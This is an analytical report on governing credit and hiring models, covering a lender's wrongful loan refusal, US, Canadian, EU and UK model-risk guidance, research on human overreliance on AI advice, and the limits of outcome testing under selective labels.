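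Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, sees an accountability gap among senior managers. Much depends on what counts as a reasonable step for an executive who can't follow the analysis herself. If commissioning a validation report and reading the summary is enough, the head of lending could meet her legal duty without knowing anything about the 612.

### One refusal, five departments

The lender's purchasing manager signs the vendor's contract in January. During a sales call, the vendor mentions that the model's training data contains hardly any vehicle loans. She is buying the model for credit cards, so she doesn't write this down. Her notes cover the price, the security checks and the 50 test cases.

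The data team then connects the model to the lender's records. A daily file of customers' debts costs more than a quarterly one, so the team buys the quarterly file and notes the choice in a support ticket.

In March, a validator in the risk department tests the model on past credit card customers. It works well, and she approves it for cards in her report. The head of lending reads only the first line, which contains the word "approved", and in May starts using the model for van loans too. The legal team checks the wording of the refusal letters, but nobody asks it to check whether the reasons are true.

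The plumber clears her debt in May and applies in June, when the lender is still using the April file. The lender refuses her. When she complains, a clerk looks her up and finds an unpaid debt, as the refusal letter says.

The staff collectively know enough to put this right. The data team knows why the debt is out of date, and the validator knows she never tested the model on van loans. The purchasing manager knows that the lender may rerun the application without the debt, which would give a score of 661. The clerk knows none of this and has no obvious person to ask. The vendor has withheld nothing relevant, and the same problem could arise even if the model were a simple points table. Each team recorded what its own job required, but no team was responsible for answering the plumber.

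A shared record for each model would help. The Federal Reserve describes model inventories as common practice among banks. An entry for this model could list its approved uses, the age of the debt data and the right to run tests. Someone would have to keep the entry current, and the clerk would need permission to read it. The Federal Reserve also advises banks to consider extra analysis before they extend a model to a new use, but the head of lending didn't realise that van loans were a new use.

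### Owner, validator and auditor

Large banks usually divide responsibility for a model among an owner, an independent validator and an internal auditor. The owner, here the head of lending, decides what the model is for and answers for its performance. The validator tests the model and recommends corrections. For example, the validator might find that 6% of self-employed customers with scores near 612 default, when the model predicts 9%.

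According to the Federal Reserve, internal audit generally evaluates whether a bank's model risk practices are rigorous and whether staff follow the policies. The auditor would therefore ask whether the validator had enough expertise and independence, and whether anyone acted on her recommendation. The auditor would not normally repeat the validator's calculations.

Separating developers from validators guards against conflicts of interest. A developer whose bonus depends on launching the model by June has a reason to overlook the difference between 6% and 9%. But the Federal Reserve now stresses that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous it is rather than on reporting lines. A small bank could reasonably have an expert from another team validate the model.

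A bank can fill all three roles well and still have nobody who can explain to a customer why it refused them a loan. The Federal Reserve defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and one wrongly refused $12,000 loan costs a bank very little. Outside banking, the roles may not exist. A retailer that switches on a ranking feature in its recruitment software may have, at most, an owner for it.

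### The US guidance of 2011 and 2026

Much of this division comes from SR 11-7, guidance issued in April 2011 by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. American Banker traces the guidance to the 2008 financial crisis, before which banks had relied on complex models that underestimated how much losses would coincide. On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2.

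| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main audience | Banks of all sizes, with simpler practices at smaller ones | Banks with over $30 billion in assets |
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods that turn data into estimates | Only complex methods, and no simple arithmetic or rules without a statistical, economic or financial theory behind them |
| How often to review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
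| Vendor models | Banks should require development evidence and test results from vendors | Banks should develop an understanding of the model, even if the vendor withholds parts of it |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The new definition clearly covers a neural network that scores applicants. It leaves out a rule that refuses anyone with a past bankruptcy, although that rule might refuse more people than the network does.

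SR 26-2 is not binding. Supervisors will not criticise a bank just for ignoring it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unlawful, unsafe or unsound practices. SR 11-7 was also officially guidance, but American Banker notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule under the law that lets Congress review regulations. According to the article, bank examiners will probably keep asking how a bank tests and challenges its AI, whatever the new document is called.

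Even when a vendor withholds its code or data, the Federal Reserve expects the bank or an outside party to validate the product. Good practice includes understanding the model's design, development data and performance, and then monitoring its results. If the vendor adapted its model for van loans, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, attached to SR 26-2, says the lender should document, justify and evaluate the changes. Under SR 11-7, a lender could also show a reluctant vendor the passage about requiring test results, but it now has less to cite in a negotiation.

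The agencies accept that a bank may sometimes have to use a model before validating it, for example because of an urgent business need, if it pays more attention to the model's limits and applies suitable controls. They don't define "urgent", so a manager with a launch date may interpret it broadly.

The agencies left generative and agentic AI out of SR 26-2 because they consider it "novel and rapidly evolving", and they expect each bank to choose its own controls for it. If a language model reads the plumber's bank statements and passes her income to a conventional credit model, SR 26-2 covers only the credit model. A validator would still have reason to check the income figure, because input quality affects the credit model's risk.

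### Arguments about the lighter approach

The American Bankers Association welcomed SR 26-2, saying it made room for responsible innovation. According to American Banker's article, which partly supports this argument, SR 11-7 was designed for conventional statistical models, and applying it rigidly to language models was slowing down careful projects.

The lighter approach could also save reviewers' time. Under SR 26-2, a bank may need to do little more than list an immaterial model and watch for changes that would make it material. A bank with a backlog of 120 systems, like the retailer's, could handle most of its note-taking tools this way and review its main credit model much sooner.

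The article's main objection is that the agencies removed a framework that didn't fit generative and agentic AI without replacing it. Its particular concern is agents that work in a chain, because one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input. It cites a finding by Galileo AI, which sells AI testing tools, that one compromised agent corrupted 87% of later decisions within four hours. That figure must depend heavily on how the company set up its test, so it is weak evidence about banks. The concern is still reasonable, since a chain of agents can pass on a mistake long before a quarterly review.

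The lender may also bear most of the cost of a mistake. According to American Banker, vendors' contracts cap their liability at 12 months of fees, and new standard wording lets insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. If a lender pays $60,000 a year for a tool that writes refusal letters, it might recover at most $60,000 from the vendor, however many applicants sued.

For refused applicants, the $30 billion limit is arguably a bigger problem than the exclusion of generative AI. Smaller banks are often the least able to negotiate with vendors or hire statisticians, and SR 26-2 mostly leaves them to their own practices unless they have significant exposure to model risk. But a bank with 40 employees could never have done much under SR 11-7 either, and Regulation B still applies to lenders of every size.

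### Canada, the EU and the UK

Canada has taken a broader approach. *Guideline E-23* (2025), from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, takes effect on 1 May 2027. It applies to federally regulated banks and insurers, including small ones, in proportion to their risks, and its definition of a model expressly includes AI. If a bank with offices in Toronto and New York uses a language model to assess loan files, the model could fall under the Canadian guideline but outside SR 26-2. Both documents set out principles instead of detailed rules, so their effect will depend largely on how supervisors apply them.

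The EU's AI Act will impose binding duties on deployers of high-risk systems, which include most systems for credit scoring and hiring but not software that orders stock such as umbrellas. The EU has postponed these duties for credit and hiring to December 2027. Deployers will have to monitor these systems, keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. At the plumber's lender, the analyst has the competence and the head of lending has the authority, so neither could provide this oversight alone.

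The FCA has said it will not introduce AI-specific rules. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, notes that firms welcomed this but struggled to work out how the existing rules applied. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (October 2026) responds with examples of good and poor practice from the regulator's supervision, contacts with industry and AI testing programmes. The examples cover the treatment of customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience (a firm's ability to keep working when something fails).

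A media alert reproduced in Wraight's *Data Quality for AI Governance* (2026) summarises the FCA's findings as weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports a further concern about dependence on vendors. Rundle thinks the findings do little to clarify what the regulator expects. Examples do have this weakness, because an executive may recognise her own firm in an example of poor practice without learning how much improvement would be enough. In November the FCA added *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for financial firms and technology providers in an area that the US agencies had left out.

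### Who can use the explanation tools

Even a lender with clear ownership needs people who can interpret an explanation. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at some 30 organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020). Most of the explanation methods in use served machine learning engineers looking for faults in their models, rather than the people affected by the decisions. Applicants can still benefit when an engineer finds a fault, but a chart that helps an engineer is not much use to a clerk who has to explain a decision to an applicant.

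Specialists also had trouble with interpretability tools. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 more about SHAP and one other tool. Few participants could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed, and the researchers concluded that data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them.

Both studies are old, and today's staff may have more practice, but later research gives only limited grounds for optimism. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared people with and without a background in AI and found that both groups had unwarranted faith in numbers, though for different reasons. If the software shows "credit history: −0.31", the lender's analyst might trust the figure because she knows the method, and the clerk might trust it because it looks precise.

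Hiring more data scientists may therefore not be enough. The lender needs someone who knows which applicants the plumber was compared with to get the −0.31, and who knows enough about lending to notice that a quarterly debt file could be out of date.

### Whether reviewers notice wrong answers

Many organisations rely on a person to catch the system's mistakes. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) tested this by having 181 professional recruiters assess 44 CVs with the help of AI. Recruiters who had a better AI system judged the applications less accurately than those who had a worse one, apparently because they made less effort. Better models may therefore not solve the problem, because although they make fewer mistakes, reviewers may miss more of those that remain.

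Reviewers can also take on a system's bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people saw AI recommendations while choosing candidates for various jobs. When the recommendations favoured a particular racial group, participants did too, in up to 90% of cases. This was an online study in which nobody was hired, so recruiters who had to work with the new employee might be more careful.

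Explanations don't reliably help. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. But *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023), in which 731 people worked on mazes with an AI's help, found that explanations reduced blind acceptance when they made the AI's answer much easier to check.

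The two results are consistent if the effect of an explanation depends on whether the reviewer can check it. A loan officer who reads "unpaid debt of $900" can look at the plumber's bank statement and see the payment. She has no quick way to check "credit history: −0.31", so she will probably either accept it or ignore it.

Another option is to make reviewers think before they see the recommendation. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that do this, such as asking people to decide for themselves first. The designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but participants gave the worst ratings to the ones that worked best. These designs also take time, and a loan officer who spends three minutes on each of 150 recommendations has already filled seven and a half hours. If 2% of the recommendations are wrong, she will see three errors in that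 day, and her attention is likely to drift at some point.

A lender could test its reviewers by planting a few wrong recommendations among the real ones and counting how many they catch. It would have to remove the planted cases before any customer got a letter. If reviewers caught four out of 20, the lender would know their approval wasn't much of a safeguard.

### Whether complexity matters more

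A data scientist might object that ownership and skills are secondary, because reorganising departments will not make a deep neural network explainable. The Federal Reserve partly supports this view. It treats complexity as a source of risk and accepts that, for some models, measures of interpretability or comparisons with other models may be more practical than evaluating the underlying theory.

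We can test the objection by supposing that the lender replaces its network with a points table and keeps its staff as they were. The clerk can now see how many points the plumber lost for the unpaid debt. But she still has the April file, and she still doesn't know that nobody tested the table on van loans.

The lender could instead keep the network and fix the organisation. The clerk passes the complaint to the analyst, who finds the old file, removes the debt and gets a score of 661. The head of lending then approves the loan. This works even though nobody can say exactly how the network combined the plumber's data. But if the debt had really been unpaid and the plumber had asked for the main reason for her refusal, the answer might have depended on which applicants the analyst compared her with, even in a better-organised lender.

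The Earnest and Apple Card cases also suggest that complexity is not the main cause, because the reasons seem to have been lost between the model and the customer.

People may also misread a simple model. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) ran experiments in which 3,800 people in total estimated flat prices with a model's help. Those who could see the workings of a model with few features were better at predicting its output. But people who saw a model's workings were worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, possibly because they had too much information to take in.

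The objection is therefore strongest when the data are right, the lender is using the model as intended, and the applicant wants to know how much each factor counted. It is weak when the file is out of date or the lender is using the model for a purpose nobody tested it for. A lender can't easily tell which kind of case is more common among its refusals, because it would have to explain them first. But it can check the age of a data file in minutes, while replacing the model could take months.

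## Whether testing results can replace explaining decisions

The plumber's lender could also stop trying to explain individual refusals and instead judge its model by results, which is called outcome testing. It would measure how often the model was right over thousands of loans and check whether the model treated different groups fairly. If the results were good enough, it arguably wouldn't matter much that nobody could explain why the plumber scored 612.

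### The case for outcome testing

At its most persuasive, the argument runs like this:

1. People can't reliably explain their own decisions, so organisations have always acted on decisions without knowing the true reasons.
2. An algorithm is easier to examine than a person, because a tester can change one fact about an applicant and run it again.
3. What matters most is that decisions are accurate and fair over many cases.
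4. Outcome testing measures accuracy and fairness, so an organisation that tests its results doesn't need to explain its decisions.

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) compares algorithms with human decision-makers. It cites behavioural research in which people often don't know why they chose something and make up reasons afterwards. A loan officer might say she refused a plumber because of his irregular income, and believe it, when his accent had put her off. Nobody can repeat the interview with only the accent changed, but a tester can change one feature in an application and run the algorithm again. The tester can also look up which data the developers used and what they trained the algorithm to predict.

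The claim about accuracy has a well-known defence in medicine. According to *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026), Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors often lack a theory of why their treatments work, so it makes little sense to hold AI to a higher standard. For example, doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it relieved pain. London concluded that preferring an explainable system to a more accurate one can harm patients, such as by leaving diseases undiagnosed. He was writing about fields where causes are poorly understood, and lending is arguably one of them, since nobody has a full theory of why people default.

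Buijsman also describes later defenders. Durán and Jongsma argued in 2021 that people can trust a system's results if a reliable process produces them. They count expert knowledge as part of reliability, so a system that rated criminality from photographs of faces would not qualify even if it scored well in tests. Krishnan argued in 2020 that testers can find discrimination by examining the distribution of outcomes, without explaining the model.

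### Whether people are a fair comparison

The behavioural evidence suggests that loan officers don't always know why they made a decision, so a model shouldn't be compared with an officer who always does. But this doesn't legally excuse lenders from explaining a model's refusals, since Regulation B requires accurate reasons for loan officers' refusals too.

Buijsman adds that even an imperfect explanation gives other people something to judge. If the officer cites irregular income, her manager can check the bank statements, find a steady $5,000 a month and reverse the refusal, even if income didn't influence her decision. A score of 612 with no explanation gives the manager nothing to check.

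A model's mistakes can also affect more decisions than one person's. An applicant refused by a prejudiced loan officer can try another lender, but if several lenders buy the same score, they may all refuse her because of the same error.

### Who can rerun the model

A tester can rerun an algorithm only with access to it, so Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require organisations to store every component, including the training data, and make it available for experiments. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect. They focus on proving discrimination, so they don't defend the whole argument for outcome testing. The plumber's lender, whose vendor returns one score per application, lacks the access they call for, as do the plaintiffs who couldn't get Workday's bias tests.

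Rerunning an application with altered details can also explain the decision. If the lender removes the plumber's cleared debt and the score rises to 661, it has found a counterfactual explanation. So although the ease of examining algorithms is a good reason to give lenders access to them, it does little to justify leaving refusals unexplained.

### An accurate model and an accurate decision

A model's test score also doesn't show how good the final decisions are if people can overrule the model. Schemmer and colleagues, whose 2023 study Buijsman describes, asked people to spot deceptive hotel reviews. Those advised by an AI system that was right 86% of the time got 53.9% right, compared with 55.5% for those without it. When people disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment instead relied too much on an accurate system.

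Buijsman concludes that people who care only about outcomes should also want explanations. This doesn't quite follow, because a defender of outcome testing could accept the evidence and test the whole process, including the loan officers. Buijsman also acknowledges that explanations don't reliably improve people's decisions. His argument is therefore a stronger case for testing lenders' decisions as well as their models than for requiring lenders to explain those decisions.

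### The loans nobody made

Outcome testing needs outcomes, and a lender never finds out whether someone it refused would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans. The lender approves 600, and 30 of them default, a rate of 5%. If it had approved everyone, the default rate would have been:

(30 + defaults among the 400 refused applicants) ÷ 1,000

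The default rate across all applicants would be 3% if none of the 400 refused applicants would have defaulted, and 43% if all of them would have. Neither extreme is plausible, but the lender can't rule them out from its repayment records alone. A bigger sample wouldn't narrow the range, which is 40 percentage points wide because the lender refused 40% of applicants. A lender with a million applicants and the same proportions would get the same range.

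The 5% is therefore little help in judging the refusals. If 390 of the 400 would have defaulted, nearly all the refusals were correct, but if only 10 would have, the model rejected 390 people who would have repaid.

The lender would have the same difficulty choosing between two models. Suppose a vendor offers a new model that would also have approved 600 people, 500 whom the old model approved and 100 whom it refused. Of the 500, 20 defaulted. The lender has never lent to the other 100, so the new model's default rate could be anywhere from 3.3% to 20%. It would be lower than the old model's only if fewer than 10 of those 100 would have defaulted.

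Some fairness tests avoid this problem. An impact ratio uses only selection rates, and New York's regulator could compare Apple Card applicants with similar credit characteristics without knowing who would have repaid. These tests can be better evidence on an accusation of discrimination than an explanation of one couple's credit limits. But a lender may also want to know whether it wrongly refuses good borrowers more often in one group than another. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) points out that no one can calculate measures that depend on the true outcome, like this one, without further assumptions.

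### Ways to narrow the range

One option is to estimate the missing outcomes from similar people who got loans, a method called reject inference by extrapolation. Suppose the lender divides its applicants by length of credit history:

| Credit history | Approved | Defaulted | Refused | Estimated defaults among refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 400 | 12 (3%) | 100 | 3 |
| Short | 200 | 18 (9%) | 300 | 27 |
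| Total | 600 | 30 | 400 | 30 |

The estimated default rate for all 1,000 is 6%, which is much more useful than a range of 3% to 43%. But it depends on the assumption that approved and refused people with the same recorded history would default equally often. If an officer had refused people for being evasive on the phone, and they would have defaulted twice as often as approved people with the same history, the rate would be 9%.

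*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives exact estimates under an assumption like this one and a second, strict overlap, which for a lender means that every kind of applicant has some chance of approval. The plumber's lender decides by score alone, so no officer's hidden impressions affect the result. But it refuses everyone below 640, so it has no borrowers with scores like hers and can only assume that the pattern above 640 continues below it. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) similarly warn in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections often fail even when the decision-maker had no hidden information.

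One proposal is to use consistency among experts to make up for some of the missing outcomes. This is sensible if the experts agree because they are right. But if every loan officer wrongly distrusts self-employed people, their agreement would look like evidence that self-employed people are bad credit risks.

Disagreement between decision-makers can help too. Suppose the lender randomly assigns 1,000 applications to each of two officers. The stricter officer approves 600, of whom 30 default, while the other approves 800, of whom 62 default. Apart from chance differences between the two groups, the second officer's results put the default rate for all applicants between 6.2% and 26.2%, half the width of the original range. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses such disagreements to learn a model. It gives conditions for an exact answer, describes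 them as overly strong, and derives a range for cases where they fail. A lender that applies one model and one threshold to everybody has no such disagreements to use.

The most direct method is to approve some refused applicants at random. This requires much weaker assumptions, but somebody has to approve loans that the model predicts will default. If the lender approved 40 of the 400 refused applicants and six defaulted, its best estimate of the default rate for all 1,000 applicants would be 9%, with a plausible range of roughly 6% to 15%. On $12,000 loans, the six defaults could cost up to $72,000.

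### What an explanation can find

Even if every outcome were known, a test over many cases wouldn't show which decisions were wrong. Because the lender refused the plumber, its mistake in counting her cleared debt against her will never appear in its default figures. Her complaint is the lender's best chance of finding the mistake, and she is more likely to complain usefully if she knows the debt was counted.

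Explanations can also reveal that a model's accuracy depends on conditions that using the model would change. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, discuss a model that learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real because asthma patients went to hospital earlier and got faster treatment, so a test on past patients would have confirmed it. But if a hospital had used the model to decide who could wait, it would have delayed the treatment that had lowered those patients' risk. Anyone with a little medical knowledge could see the danger once they knew what the model had learned.

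A similar problem could arise in lending. Suppose a lender trains a model during a pause in student loan payments, when people with student debt have more cash and rarely default on other loans. The model learns to associate student debt with low risk, and it passes a test on a separate set of loans from the same period. When payments resume, borrowers with student debt start to default, and the lender might need a year of losses to notice. An analyst who saw before then that student debt was raising people's scores would probably ask why.

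Intuition is less useful when a pattern is merely strange. Selbst and Barocas cite a finding that employees who had installed a web browser that didn't come with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. The pattern might reflect initiative or be a coincidence. Knowing that a hiring tool considers an applicant's browser doesn't settle whether it should. Selbst and Barocas think machine learning is valuable largely because it finds patterns people wouldn't think of, so rejecting every odd one would lose much of its benefit.

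They therefore want developers to document why they built a model as they did, including the options they rejected. For credit, the documentation would show whether the developers aimed to minimise defaults or maximise profit, and how the lender uses the predictions. A predatory lender could use an accurate model of default to find people who would accept an unfairly high interest rate, and testing the model's accuracy would not reveal this.

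### Whether applicants have a right to an explanation

Some philosophers think an organisation may owe people explanations even if its outcomes would be just as good without them. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, bases such a right on informed self-advocacy, which is people's ability to represent their interests to decision-makers, plan around the rules, and challenge mistakes or unfairness. She argues that this ability matters most in institutions that people can't realistically avoid and where others have power over them. For example, someone who needs credit to buy a home or start a business can't easily opt out of lending.

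Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to answer a possible objection that audits already protect people from unfair treatment. Behm applied for low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Vredenburgh argues that most applicants with the same evidence but no lawyer in the family wouldn't have known it was significant.

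She proposes a fairly modest right. Organisations would have to give the general rules and the reasons for them, with free expert help for people using this information, but not a full account of each calculation. She describes an Australian system that looked for welfare overpayments by spreading people's yearly income evenly over the year, which produced false debts for people with seasonal work. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct mistakes without knowing how the system had processed their own file.

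An organisation could explain a complex model's decisions with a simpler set of rules that roughly matches the model. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, call explainable AI "fool's gold" and would rather face the trade-off between a model's accuracy and how directly people can interpret it. Their criticism is serious for the plumber, because the simple rules might be wrong in her case, but less so for someone who wants to know whether card balances generally affect decisions.

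Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that such a right is usually unnecessary, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to protect people. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but think these cases are too rare to justify the right. Nobody seems to have counted such cases in lending. Even if only one refusal in 200 were a mistake of this kind, a lender that refused 1,200 people a month would make 72 a year.

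Cordasco and Véliz object that self-advocacy requires explanations that are true and others can check. They think requiring such explanations would make decisions less accurate when decision-makers have to discover what makes a good candidate and can't set fixed criteria in advance. This trade-off affects human decisions too. The objection is more convincing for choosing a chief executive than for refusing a $12,000 loan at a fixed threshold. Cordasco and Véliz also accept that organisations sometimes owe people detailed explanations on other grounds, namely legality, fairness and trust.

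An explanation may also take more time than people have. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) models explanation as a search for an idea that both people already know and that can lead to the new one. If the explainer knows N ideas and the two share K of them, the expected number of attempts is N ÷ (K + 1). With 100 ideas, sharing four means 20 attempts on average, and sharing 19 means five. A statistician explaining something to a plumber on a ten-minute call might therefore run out of time, even if both try in good faith. The model is simplified, but it supports Vredenburgh's proposal for free experts, who would know both how the lender works and how to talk to its customers.

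### How the three sectors differ

The case for outcome testing is much better in supply chains than in credit or hiring:

| | When results appear | Results that stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Sales forecasts | Within days or weeks | Purchases customers would have made if stock hadn't run out |
| Credit | After months or years | Repayment by refused applicants |
| Hiring | After months, often as managers' ratings | Job performance of rejected applicants |

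A retailer can compare its forecasts with sales for hundreds of products every week. These forecasts are about products rather than people with a right to an explanation, so explanations mainly help the planner decide when to change an order.

The retailer had 400 applicants for one warehouse supervisor job. If the person it hires does well, the share of applicants who would have done well could be anywhere from 0.25% to 100%. Her manager's rating of her work is also a matter of opinion. If managers underrate older workers, a tool that accurately predicts managers' ratings will underrate them too.

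Vredenburgh defends the US practice of requiring reasons for every credit refusal but asking employers to justify themselves only when there is evidence of discrimination. She argues that one loan decision matters more than one employer's decision about one application. Her argument is less convincing if hundreds of employers use the same tool, because one unexplained fault could lead them all to reject the same person.

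### What testing demands of an organisation

Outcome testing needs less access to the model than explanation does. A lender that receives only scores can compare default rates among borrowers who scored 650 and those who scored 700. It doesn't need the vendor's permission, because it holds the repayment records. A lender might therefore be able to test its approved loans well even if it can't explain any of its refusals.

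Testing a model's results takes many cases and a long time. Suppose a lender's model predicts that 9% of self-employed borrowers with scores just above 640 will default, when the true rate is 6%. The lender would need about 650 such loans for an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. If it makes 200 a year and the vendor retrains the model every year, it will never have enough loans to test any one version.

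Testing also needs many of the same records, skills and authority as explanation. A lender that didn't record which model version it used can't tell whether a rise in defaults came from the November update or from the economy. Most financial firms in the Cambridge survey said they didn't monitor their models for bias, which means many of them can't claim that testing makes up for what they can't explain. But the published figures don't show whether the firms that struggle to explain decisions are also the ones that don't test.

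The lender must also choose what to test. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are 760 groups of people defined by two of them, such as self-employed renters. If the lender tested each group at the usual 5% significance level, it would expect about 38 false alarms even if the model had no faults. It needs a reason to test some groups before others, and an explanation can provide one. A lender that knew student debt was raising its applicants' scores would test borrowers with student loans first.
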